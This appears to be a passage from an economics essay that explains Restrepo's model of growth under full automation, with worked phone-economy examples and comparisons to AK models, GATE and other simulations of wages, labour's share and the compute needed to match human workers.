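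Constant returns to scale now make output proportional to the pool of compute. Suppose 100 units of compute are divided among tasks in the way that produces the most output. With 200 units, every task can get twice as much, which doubles output. No other division of the 200 units can produce more, because halving every task's share would then give more output from 100 units than the best division does.

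The pool is largest when each worker does the task with the highest compute requirement among those they can do. That requirement is the worker's compute-equivalent, and H is the sum of all workers' compute-equivalents. If ten people can each do either phone task, they all assemble, and H is 10 × 8 = 80. If five can only design and five can only assemble, H is 5 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 50.

In the phone economy, the best plan gives half of the pool to each task. Split this way, one unit of compute produces a quarter of a unit of design and a sixteenth of a unit of assembly, enough for an eighth of a phone. A is therefore 1/8, and output with ten flexible workers is (Q + 80)/8. With 8,000 units of compute, this again gives 1,010 phones an hour.

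This formula is exact with 80 or more units of compute. With 20 units it would give 12.5 phones, but the economy makes only 10, because the ideal plan would remove compute from assembly, where only people work at that point and there is no compute to remove. In general, A(Q + H) is an upper bound on output until machines work on every task. Restrepo states the result as a limit partly because compute requirements may still be falling towards their terminal values.

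If machines leave some supplementary tasks to people, the general version of Proposition 2 adds a separate term for the people whose most compute-intensive task is one of these. Their contribution is always worth less than the compute that could replace them, because otherwise machines would take over the work. In the earlier decoration example, machine decoration takes three units of compute, and with D human decorators, output approaches Q + D. The decorators add D to output, while the compute needed to replace them would add 3D elsewhere.

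### From multiplication to addition

Before machines can assemble phones, output in the phone economy is √(Q/2 × L), where L is the number of assemblers. Compute multiplies what people do, so the economy makes no phones without people, and an extra assembler adds more phones when there is more compute. Once machines can assemble phones too, output is (Q + 8L)/8. Losing all ten workers then reduces output by ten phones an hour, whether the economy was making 20 or 1,010.

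Restrepo points out that this change from a multiplicative to an additive relation happens whatever the original production function was. Workers and compute become interchangeable, because the economy can make up for a missing worker with a fixed amount of compute. One task still can't substitute for another, since a phone needs both design and assembly.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the same change in an economy that can turn capital into either ordinary equipment or robots. A robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, and output combines equipment and work with σ = 1. At first, robots cost more than they add, so the economy builds only equipment, and output depends on capital multiplied by labour. If equipment has a weight of one third, robots become worthwhile when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one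 worker. After that, output is the sum of one term proportional to capital and another proportional to labour.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses a simpler model to show how the multiplicative relation weakens as automation spreads. Machines do a fraction f of the tasks, and output is proportional to capital raised to the power f times labour raised to the power 1 − f. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, doubling capital alone raises output by 87 percent. Output doubles only when f reaches 1. Labour then no longer affects output, whereas in Restrepo's formula people are still a source of compute.

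### What determines A

Restrepo leaves A general because the production function is general. With a constant σ and equal weights, it has an explicit formula. The marginal product of a task is then (Y/X(ω))^(1/σ), and producing one more unit of the task takes α(ω) units of compute, each worth A. Under the best plan these are equal:

(Y/X(ω))^(1/σ) = A·α(ω)

Solving for the quantity of the task gives X(ω) = Y·(A·α(ω))^(−σ). Multiplying this by α(ω) and adding up over all tasks gives the size of the pool, which must equal Y/A. The result is:

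A = 1 / (Σ α(ω)^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

The same steps give each task's share of the pool:

α(ω)^(1−σ) / Σ α^(1−σ)

As σ approaches zero, A approaches 1 over the sum of the compute requirements, because the economy then needs tasks in fixed proportions and a unit of output requires one unit of every task. At σ = 1 the formula does not apply, and the product form of the production function applies instead. Every task then gets the same share of the pool, and A is 1 divided by the product of the number of tasks and the geometric mean of their requirements. For the phone economy, that is 1/(2 × √(2 × 8)), or 1/8 as before.

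When σ is below 1, tasks that need more compute get larger shares of it, because the economy can't easily get by with less of those tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and machines need one unit of compute to do what a person does in 99 of them, but 10,000 units in the last. The table compares this economy with one in which every task needs one unit.

| σ | Share of compute used on the hard task | Output per unit of compute, relative to an economy without the hard task's extra requirement |
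|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 1% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 99% |

With σ = 0.3, a single task out of a hundred takes up most of the compute and lowers output about 17-fold. Yet in every row, doubling compute doubles output. For a given path of compute, bottlenecks therefore lower the level of output but don't change its long-run growth rate. With σ = 0.3, the economy reaches any given output about four doublings of compute later than it would without the bottleneck.

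The gap between real tasks could be much wider than this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds on the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more compute than logic and mathematics. In Bara's rough example, physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. Bara wrongly describes Restrepo as assuming equal requirements, but the formula for A allows for such a gap. With two equally weighted tasks and σ = 1, the gap makes output about 3,200 times lower than if physical work required only as much compute as cognitive work. With σ = ½, output is 2.5 million times lower. Offsetting these losses would take about 12 and 21 doublings of compute, respectively.

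### The growth rate of output

When A and H are constant, an increase in compute raises output by A times that increase. Dividing by total output, A(Q + H), gives the growth rate:

g_Y = g_Q · Q/(Q + H)

Here g_Q is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by 40 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent when Q equals H, by 36 percent when Q is nine times H, and by 39.6 percent when Q is 99 times H. As human labour becomes a negligible part of the pool, the growth rate of output approaches that of compute. This result, Restrepo's Proposition 3, requires no other form of technological progress.

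Falling compute requirements can add to this growth. In the slides, Restrepo calls a fall in α algorithmic progress and growth in Q computing progress. Halving every α has the same effect on machine work as doubling Q. Suppose that all the requirements fall at a common rate, a. A then rises at that rate, while H falls at the same rate because each worker saves less compute. The human contribution to output, A·H, therefore stays constant, while the machine contribution, A·Q, grows at the rate g_Q + a. Output growth becomes:

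g_Y = (g_Q + a) · Q/(Q + H)

In the long run this approaches g_Q + a. Thompson and colleagues note that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of compute but eventually reach theoretical limits. Restrepo's premise that requirements settle at positive values also implies a limit. The extra growth from better algorithms must therefore end, though it leaves output permanently higher. If all requirements fall tenfold before settling, each unit of compute ends up producing ten times as much.

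Progress is unlikely to be equally fast in every task. For small changes, the percentage rise in A equals the average percentage fall in the tasks' compute requirements, with each task weighted by its share of the pool. In the 100-task economy with σ = ½, halving the requirement of the hard task raises output per unit of compute by about 37 percent, the same as halving the requirements of the other 99. Even if those 99 needed no compute, output per unit of compute would rise only about fourfold. So when σ is below 1, rapid progress in most tasks does little for long-run growth unless the most demanding tasks improve too.

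### Comparison with AK models

Output is also proportional to an input in older "AK" models, where it equals a constant, A, times the stock of capital, K. The standard reference, Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990), uses such models to explain how differences in taxes and saving could make some countries grow permanently faster than others. Capital there includes both machines and human skills, so the economy can accumulate everything it uses in production. Output is proportional to the input in both Rebelo's and Restrepo's models because there is only one input and returns to scale are constant.

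Rebelo also shows that growth can continue even if consumer goods require land, as long as the economy has a "core" of capital goods that can be produced without using land or other fixed inputs, directly or indirectly. For compute to drive growth in a similar way, chips, power plants and the machines that build them would have to form such a core.

In an AK model, output grows because people save part of it and turn it into new capital. If they invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the growth rate is sA − δ. Restrepo instead takes the path of compute as given, so A affects the level of output but not its growth rate.

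If an economy has to pay for new compute out of its own output, bottlenecks can reduce growth as well as the level of output. Latham-Proença works through the figures that Korinek and Suh use for a fully automated economy. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, a tenth of the capital wears out annually, and people invest 56 percent of output in the long run, which gives growth of 18 percent a year. If demanding tasks halved output per unit of capital to 0.25, growth in that model would drop to 5.5 percent, even though people would invest a larger share of output, 62 percent.

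Rising productivity also affects growth differently: compute requirements that fall at a steady rate add a fixed amount to growth in Restrepo's model, whereas a steady rise in A makes the growth rate of an AK model increase over time. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, so as A rises, robots that double their numbers in one year might triple them in the next.

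AK models are often criticized for depending on a "knife-edge" assumption. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains, output must be exactly proportional to capital. If output is instead proportional to capital raised to a power slightly below 1, growth from accumulation alone eventually fades out, while if the power is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit.

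The criticism has less force against Restrepo's model. Suppose that doubling every task raised output by only 93 percent, so that output was proportional to (Q + H)^0.95. Long-run growth would then be 0.95 times the growth rate of compute, or 38 percent a year instead of 40. Growth would not fade out, because compute in the model does not depend on output.

### Constant returns and movable compute

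Exact proportionality requires constant returns. If a fixed input such as land earned 5 percent of income and combined with everything else at σ = 1, output would be proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.95, as in the example. Trammell and Korinek put the present income share of natural resources below 5 percent. A fixed input that combined with the rest at σ below 1 would instead eventually stop growth.

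Constant returns also fail when demand shifts with income, as Thompson and colleagues object. In the earlier example, the need for food rose with the square root of consumption, and the need for healthcare rose in proportion to it. If a unit of either good takes one unit of compute, consumption levels of 1, 10,000 and 100 million require 4, 12,100 and 102 million units of compute. At first consumption grows faster than compute, because the need for food rises more slowly than consumption. Later, consumption and compute grow at almost the same rate. But if the need for healthcare rose with the square of consumption, consumption would eventually grow only half as fast as compute.

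Catalini and colleagues dispute the proportional relationship for a different reason, arguing that AI labour without matching human oversight produces "counterfeit utility", which looks like output but depletes the economy's capital. Measured output could then keep up with compute while useful output fell behind. But if machines can check work reliably using a finite amount of compute, checking is another task in the formula for A. It lowers the level of output, perhaps by a lot if checking takes much more compute than doing the work, but output stays proportional to compute.

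The derivation also assumes that compute can move freely between tasks. A worker who assembles phones counts as eight units of compute only because those eight units can do other work instead. Suppose that 90 percent of all compute in the phone economy could only do design and the rest could only do assembly. Ignoring the ten workers, output would be 0.075 phones per unit of compute instead of 0.125. Output would still be proportional to compute, because both kinds of compute grow together. But if all new compute could only do design, output would grow half as fast as compute in the long run, and with σ below 1 output would stop growing.

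Free movement is a reasonable assumption for software, since a data centre can switch from bookkeeping to chemistry within hours. It is less reasonable for physical work, where Q must also include energy and machinery, and a bricklaying robot can't do the work of a server. This limit matters less over longer periods, because people can choose which machines to build as the economy grows and old machines wear out.

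## How output rises on the way to full automation

The formula Y = A(Q + H) applies once machines work on every task. Until then, output depends on which tasks machines can do, which ones people do and how scarce compute is. A larger version of the phone economy shows the whole path to full automation. Output is still the square root of design times assembly, but there are now 100 people, each able to do either task. Machines need one unit of compute to match a designer and ten to match an assembler.

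### One economy from start to finish

Suppose that methods for automating both tasks exist from the beginning, so only compute is lacking.

| Compute | Who does the work | Phones an hour | Rise in output from 1% more compute | Value of a unit of compute, in phones | Hourly wage, in phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | 50 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | Machines and people design, people assemble | 75 | 0.33% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
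| 100 | Machines design, people assemble | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | Machines design, people assemble | 200 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Machines design, people assemble | 316 | 0.5% | 0.158 | 1.58 |
| 4,000 | Machines design, machines and people assemble | 791 | 0.8% | 0.158 | 1.58 |
| 10,000 | Machines design, machines and people assemble | 1,739 | 0.91% | 0.158 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | Machines design, machines and people assemble | 15,970 | 0.99% | 0.158 | 1.58 |

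With Q units of compute, up to 100, output is (100 + Q)/2 phones. All the compute goes into design, where one unit does as much as a person, and people move into assembly to keep the amounts of design and assembly equal. With 50 units, the machines and 25 people do the design work for 75 phones, and the other 75 people assemble them. An extra unit of compute adds half a phone, as an extra worker would.

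At 100 units of compute, the last designer moves to assembly. More compute now adds design but no assembly, so output becomes √(100·Q), or 10√Q, and doubling compute raises output by only 41 percent. Assembly grows scarcer relative to design, so the wage rises while the value of each unit of compute falls. A worker is worth one unit of compute when the economy has 100 units, and ten when it has 1,000.

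Replacing an assembler with a machine takes ten units of compute, so beyond 1,000 units the economy uses compute for both tasks. Each of the 100 assemblers then counts as ten units of compute, and output is 0.158 × (Q + 1,000). The wage and the value of a unit of compute stop changing, and output gradually becomes proportional to compute.

Output doesn't jump at either switch. At 1,000 units, the formulas for the two sides of the switch both give 316 phones, so assembling the first phone by machine gains nothing. The gain comes later. With 4,000 units, the economy makes 791 phones, compared with 632 if people still did all the assembly. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in their model of past automation. Firms switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterward because the task then improves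 as fast as machines do. They estimate that 87 percent of US private business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950.

If compute grows by 40 percent a year, output in the phone economy grows by 8 percent a year at 25 units of compute. Output growth rises to 18 percent while people do all the assembly, reaches 32 percent at 4,000 units, and approaches 40 percent after that.

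Growth can also slow before it rises. With σ = ½ instead of 1, extra design does less to make up for missing assembly, so growth falls from 17 percent a year at 100 units of compute to 10 percent at 316 units, where machines start to assemble. It then rises towards 40 percent. Someone who saw only the slowdown might conclude that assembly would always limit growth.

With σ = 1 again, if assembly had the ten-million-fold compute requirement from Bara's example, machines would start to assemble at a billion units of compute. Starting from 100 units, people would do all the assembly for about 23 doublings of compute instead of 3.3, and output would grow at roughly half the rate of compute throughout.

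### When the method arrives late

Now suppose that nobody knows how to automate assembly until compute reaches 10,000 units. By then the economy has 10,000 units of design and only 100 of assembly. It makes 1,000 phones an hour, the wage is 5 phones, and a unit of compute is worth 0.05 phones.

When the method arrives, the economy moves 4,500 units of compute into assembly. Machines add 450 units of assembly to the 100 that people do, while design drops to 5,500 units. Output jumps to √(5,500 × 550), or about 1,739 phones. The value of compute roughly triples to 0.158, because compute can now ease the shortage of assembly. The wage falls from 5 to 1.58, since ten units of compute can now replace a worker. Total wages drop from 500 phones an hour to 158, while the income from compute rises from 500 to 1,581.

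The jump is larger the longer the method is delayed:

| Compute when the method arrives | Output before | Output after | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 224 | 224 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2,000 | 447 | 474 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,739 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 15,970 | 15.8 | 1.58 |

A method that arrives at 500 units has no immediate effect, because it is still cheaper to have people do the assembly. If a method arrives late, output from then on is exactly what it would have been had the method always existed, because compute in the model does not depend on output.

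### Restrepo's two transitions

Restrepo calls a transition compute-binding if the methods always exist before it pays to use them, and algorithm-binding if the economy adopts every method as soon as someone invents it. The first table shows a compute-binding transition. Assembly in the late-arrival example follows the algorithm-binding pattern.

His Proposition 7 describes the compute-binding case when every task is a bottleneck. The value of compute falls smoothly to its long-run level, A, and total wages rise smoothly to A times H, where H is the compute-equivalent of all workers. The printed proposition leaves out the factor A. Within each group of workers, machines take over tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with the least.

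One group's wage can fall on the way to full automation, but the two-task economy is too simple to show this. Suppose phones also need chips, which are made by a hundred specialists who can do no other work. Replacing one specialist takes 100 units of compute, and output is the cube root of the product of design, assembly and chip-making.

| Compute | Wage of the 100 designers and assemblers | Wage of the 100 chip-makers | Total wages |
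|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 144 |
| 19,000 and above | 0.33 | 3.33 | 367 |

While machines are taking over design, people who still design compete with compute, so their wage falls as compute loses value. They move to assembly gradually, because it would pay less than design if they all moved at once. Once everyone has left design, the wage rises again as assembly becomes scarce. At 1,000 units of compute, machines also start to assemble. An assembler then earns the value of ten units of compute, which keeps falling until machines start to make chips at 19,000 units. Total wages rise nearly sixfold, but the designers and assemblers end up with less than they had at the start.

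Proposition 8 covers the algorithm-binding case, in which tasks are automated in the order that methods for automating them are invented. Employment in a task drops as soon as its method is invented. The value of compute can jump up, and total wages can jump up or down.

A group's wage can also rise or fall when machines take over one of its several tasks. In the three-task economy, suppose the method for automating design arrives late, and machines cannot yet do anything else. If it arrives when there are 100 units of compute, the wage of designers and assemblers falls from 0.42 to 0.33, because the displaced designers crowd into assembly. If it arrives at 1,000 units, their wage rises to 0.72, because the much greater supply of design makes assembly far more valuable. At 200 units, the wage does not change.

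When a group loses its last remaining task to machines, its wage always falls. Until then, its members earn a premium because nothing else can do work that the economy badly needs. Restrepo infers that such a transition could raise inequality sharply, with some workers earning large temporary premiums and others suffering sudden losses.

Both propositions also assume what economists call q-complementarity, which means that more of one input raises the value of the others. This holds with two tasks and constant returns, and it also holds with any number of tasks if σ is the same for every pair. It can fail when some tasks are closer substitutes than others. For example, if machines build solar panels, people build wind turbines, and the two kinds of power are perfect substitutes, then more compute means more panels and makes turbines less valuable. The turbine builders' pay then falls before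 machines can do any of their work.

In the compute-binding case, Restrepo needs this assumption only for results about the wages and employment of particular groups. Diminishing returns alone make the value of compute fall and total wages rise.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two transitions, because tasks vary widely in both the compute they require and the difficulty of inventing methods to automate them. They call for research on how many tasks belong to each transition. Restrepo also regards the two cases as extremes. The mix matters a great deal to workers, because they can go through either a gradual adjustment or a series of sudden losses on the way to the same automated economy.

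### When output is linear before full automation

At the start of the first table, output is already a simple sum of people and compute, (100 + Q)/2, even though machines do no assembly. Korinek and Suh prove a general version of this result. In their model, one unit of capital or labour does one unit of any task that machines can do. All tasks count equally, and the remaining tasks need people. If machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, output is A(K + L) as long as:

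K/L ≤ Φ/(1 − Φ)

Here K is capital and L is labour. For example, if machines can do 90 percent of tasks, output is linear as long as capital is no more than nine times labour.

The best plan produces the same amount of every task, so people must supply the 10 percent of work that machines can't do. If people make up at least 10 percent of the combined workforce of people and machines, they can cover this work, and any remaining people work alongside machines. One more person then adds as much output as one more unit of capital. The 10 percent threshold doesn't depend on σ, because the economy can already produce tasks in the best proportions.

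In the phone economy, machines design but do not yet assemble, so Φ is effectively one half and the linear stretch ends at one unit of compute per person, or 100 units. Beyond that, people become scarce again, and output stops being linear until machines start to assemble. Linear output alone therefore does not prove full automation, because output is also linear while machines are still scarce.

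Below the threshold, inventing more ways to automate adds nothing to output, since there is too little capital to use them. Above it, automation raises output, but wages first rise and then fall. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.2. Wages climb until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, back to their level before any automation, as the share of tasks machines can do approaches 91 percent. Output ends up eleven times higher. Wages fall very steeply because the same people must crowd into a rapidly shrinking set of tasks.

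### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

These results assume that capital is fixed. In their simulations, Korinek and Suh let households choose how much to save, so automation encourages investment and the extra capital makes labour scarcer. Wages then depend on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster.

All four simulations use σ = ½. Machines can initially do 61 percent of tasks, and workers receive 66 percent of income. Only the pace of automation differs:

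| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines learn 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages grow almost as fast |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; output growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
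| Bout of automation | Machines learn many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh chose 20 and 5 years to match the range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

The threshold explains when wages collapse. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so without further investment labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. The aggressive scenario reaches that point in just under three years, too soon for new investment to delay the collapse by much. Wages start at about 1.4 and drop to 0.5, which is what a unit of capital earns. The fall resembles Restrepo's algorithm-binding transition, because when machines become able to do each task does not depend on how much capital the economy has. However, each task is so small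 that wages fall steeply rather than all at once.

In the bout-of-automation scenario, the economy crosses the threshold twice. Rapid automation first makes labour abundant, then years of investment make it scarce again in the tasks machines still can't do. A wage collapse therefore doesn't prove that people have permanently lost their importance in production.

As the comparison with AK models showed, the 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on how much each unit of capital produces after full automation. Little direct evidence supports Korinek and Suh's figure of 0.5 units of output a year, because no economy has ever run on capital alone.

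### The automation path in GATE

The research organisation Epoch AI has built a more detailed simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), treats tasks as complements and adds together human and machine work within each task, as Restrepo does. But in *GATE* the growth of compute depends on investment, and the model separates the compute used to train AI systems from the compute used to run them.

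The share of tasks machines can do stays at its initial level until effective training compute, which also counts better algorithms, passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in effective training compute adds the same number of percentage points until machines can do everything. If the initial share were 10 percent and full automation required 100,000 times the threshold, each tenfold increase would add 18 points. Users can change the distance between the threshold and full automation, which Epoch AI calls the "FLOP gap". A larger gap makes automation more gradual.

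The compute used to run the systems determines how much work they do. Each task requires a certain amount of this compute, similar to Restrepo's α, and harder tasks require exponentially more. With extra runtime compute, a system can also do some tasks slightly beyond its training, up to a limit. GATE combines both of Restrepo's transitions, because either the lack of a capable enough system or a shortage of compute to run one can delay a task's automation. More compute shortens both delays in GATE, whereas Restrepo fixes the dates of inventions in advance.

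Restrepo's compute-binding transition can produce a similar curve without any training. Suppose there are many equally important tasks, σ is 1, everyone can do all of them, and their compute requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to a million. Machines then do half of the tasks at 1,000 units of compute per person, and 90 percent at about 2.3 million. Each tenfold increase in compute automates a similar share of tasks until only a few are left. Those take larger increases because so many people have moved into them.

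Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that, under the GATE model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI systems can do only 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year when they can do about 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent.

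Output can grow this fast while people still do most tasks, even though the tasks are complements, if the share of tasks that are automated is rising quickly. The default σ is about 0.6. If machine work in 30 percent of equally important tasks were unlimited and everyone moved to the other 70 percent, the combined quantity of all tasks could rise to at most 2.5 times its level without automation. Reaching that over five years would mean growth of 20 percent a year, before counting changes in other capital. If people could not change tasks, the maximum would be 1.7 times. The remaining human tasks limit how far output can rise at each level of automation, so if automation stopped at 30 percent, growth from this source would stop too.

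Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three changes that slow it down:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- People cannot move to other tasks when machines take over their own.

Growth is then 12 percent a year when AI systems can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent around full automation.

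In the documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23 percent in 2027, the result under the default settings, far too high to be plausible. Growth is this high partly because the simulated economy immediately spends about a fifth of world output on AI, and partly because AI systems in the model can replace people in every task without robots. But GATE also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. The general pattern of growth speeding up before full automation seems more credible than any of the dates.

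### Newer simulations

Automation is slower in two models from 2026. Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on how fast machines improve relative to people, and they set it to match past data. In one version, AI continues the pattern of the whole US private business sector, and growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, but the explosion occurs only once machines take over the last weak links.

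Much of the difference from GATE comes from the assumed pace of automation, but the value of σ matters too. Suppose again that tasks are equally important, people can move freely between them, and machine work is unlimited in 90 percent of them. The combined quantity of tasks could then rise at most 27-fold with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, compared with about 345-fold at GATE's default. With the lower σ, much more of the growth comes at the very end of automation.

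One weakness of the historical estimates is that Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic" and their results preliminary. Past automation may also be a poor guide to systems that can learn many kinds of work at once.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), automation also requires data, which GATE leaves out. Doing a task in this model produces data that makes machines better at it, and sometimes at related tasks, so workers help to train the machines that replace them. Automation can be fast at first, especially in a core of tasks whose data are useful for one another, while tasks with little useful data are automated more slowly.

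If the amount of capital is fixed and machines eventually take over everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share were one divided by the number of years, it would be 10 percent after ten years and 1 percent only after a hundred. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but not efficiently enough to justify the capital. This is close to Restrepo's compute-binding transition, except that the machines' efficiency improves with data.

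Growth can still be rapid despite the slow finish once people can invest in more capital. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, because data improve the machines already in use, make more tasks worth automating and never wear out. This does not happen in Restrepo's basic model, whose assumptions keep output finite at every date.

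## What people earn and what share of income they keep

However long full automation takes, the formula Y = A(Q + H) determines what people earn afterwards. In a competitive market, workers earn their marginal product. One more worker raises H by that worker's compute-equivalent, the compute needed to replace them. Each unit of compute adds A to output, so Restrepo concludes (Proposition 4) that in the long run:

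wage = A × compute-equivalent

In the phone economy with 100 people, A is 0.158 phones and each worker's compute-equivalent is ten, which gives the 1.58 phones an hour in the earlier tables.

### Why wages stay positive but stop growing

Wages stay above zero because compute always has another use. Replacing an assembler takes ten units of compute, which could make 1.58 phones an hour elsewhere, so an employer gains nothing by replacing someone who works for that wage. Wages stop growing because machines expand assembly as fast as they expand design, so more compute no longer makes assemblers scarcer.

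Better algorithms can still raise or lower the wage. With two equally important tasks and σ = 1, an assembler's wage is half the square root of the compute required for assembly divided by the compute required for design. If both requirements fall by the same proportion, the wage stays the same. If only the design requirement falls to a quarter of its level, the wage doubles to 3.16 phones, and if only the assembly requirement falls to a quarter, the wage halves to 0.79. If machines needed equal compute for both tasks, the wage would be half a phone, the same as before machines existed.

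Wages are therefore high for people who can do a task that is much harder for machines than the rest. In the earlier economy with 100 tasks, one task requires 10,000 times as much compute as each of the others. With σ = ½, this lowers output per unit of compute to about a quarter of what it would be if all tasks were equally easy, but anyone who can do the hard task does the work of 10,000 units of compute. If nearly everyone can do it, they eventually earn about 2,500 times what they earned before AGI, while the few who can do only the other 99 tasks earn about a quarter of their old wage.

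People can't get around the limit by doing supplementary work that isn't automated. In the decoration example, replacing a decorator takes three units of compute, so a decorator could earn up to three units of output before being replaced, but buyers never value the work at more than one unit. According to Restrepo, people keep doing such work because so many of them can do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute.

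In an essay on whether full automation would lower wages, Trammell also finds that wages level off when machines are perfect substitutes for people and returns to scale are constant. He argues that theory alone can't determine the level, and he rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation that it would be low. They fitted a production function to today's economy, then made capital and labour perfect substitutes while holding one parameter fixed. Trammell objects that nothing justifies fixing that parameter rather than another, and that a different choice could give any wage. In Restrepo's model the level depends on compute requirements, which nobody has measured for most tasks.

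### Labour's share of income

Total wages are A·H and total income is A(Q + H). Dividing one by the other cancels A:

labour's share = H/(Q + H)

Since H is fixed and Q grows without limit, workers' share of income falls towards zero (Proposition 5). In the phone economy H is 1,000, so workers receive half of all income at 1,000 units of compute, 9 percent at 10,000 and 1 percent at 99,000. Their total wages are 158 phones an hour in all three cases.

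The formula also sets a ceiling on labour's share before full automation, as long as machines could already do every task. Nobody can then earn more than the cost of the compute needed to do their work, because an employer would buy the compute instead. If nobody yet knows how to automate some task, people who do that task can earn more, and labour's share can exceed the ceiling.

Workers' share of income vanishes only if compute keeps growing. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers this an extreme assumption. The return on capital would have to cover depreciation and the reward savers demand forever, however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's AI quickly becomes obsolete. If compute stopped growing at three times H, workers would keep a quarter of income permanently.

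### How much compute it would take

Restrepo illustrates the rough magnitudes by using the human brain as the compute-equivalent of a person. At 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for each of 8 billion people, H is roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, or 80,000 to 8 million times his figure of 10²¹ for all the world's computers. He calls human compute "meager" compared with the 10⁵⁴ operations per second that might be possible in the very long run.

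The stock has grown a lot since the early 2023 estimate behind the 10²¹ figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so together these chips could perform about 3 × 10²² per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that H100 equivalents are based on peak specifications and that chips do less in practice.

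The brain figure is much less certain than the number of chips. One of Restrepo's sources for it is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second is enough, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is. Most of that range is below Restrepo's. The table shows how much compute the economy would need for labour's share to fall to 50 percent (Q = H) and to 1 percent (Q = 99H).

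| Operations per second to match one person | Compute at a 50% labour share | Multiple of end-2025 stock | Compute at a 1% labour share | Multiple of end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 2.5 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 250 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 25,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2,500 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 250,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 250,000 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 25 million |

The brain figure has less effect on when labour's share becomes small, because compute grows exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, and machines could do every task, labour's share would fall to 1 percent after about 5 years in the first row and 15 in the last. If the stock grew by 40 percent a year instead, this would take about 16 years in the first row and 51 in the last.

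Wages depend heavily on how much compute it takes to match a human brain. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or very roughly $16,000 a year for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, the compute to match one person would cost $80 a year if the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, $8,000 at 10¹⁵ and $8 million at 10¹⁸. This range is so wide that the brain estimates establish little about pay. The dollar figures also aren't wage forecasts, because the price of compute will change as the economy automates.

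The brain is also only a proxy for the compute-equivalent, which depends on the best available algorithms. Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* instead compares how much text AI systems process with how much people process when they think, and with how much GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length. It estimates that, on tasks GPT-5 could already do, the chips OpenAI used to run its models could do the work of about 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ operations per second per person gives only about 100,000 people.

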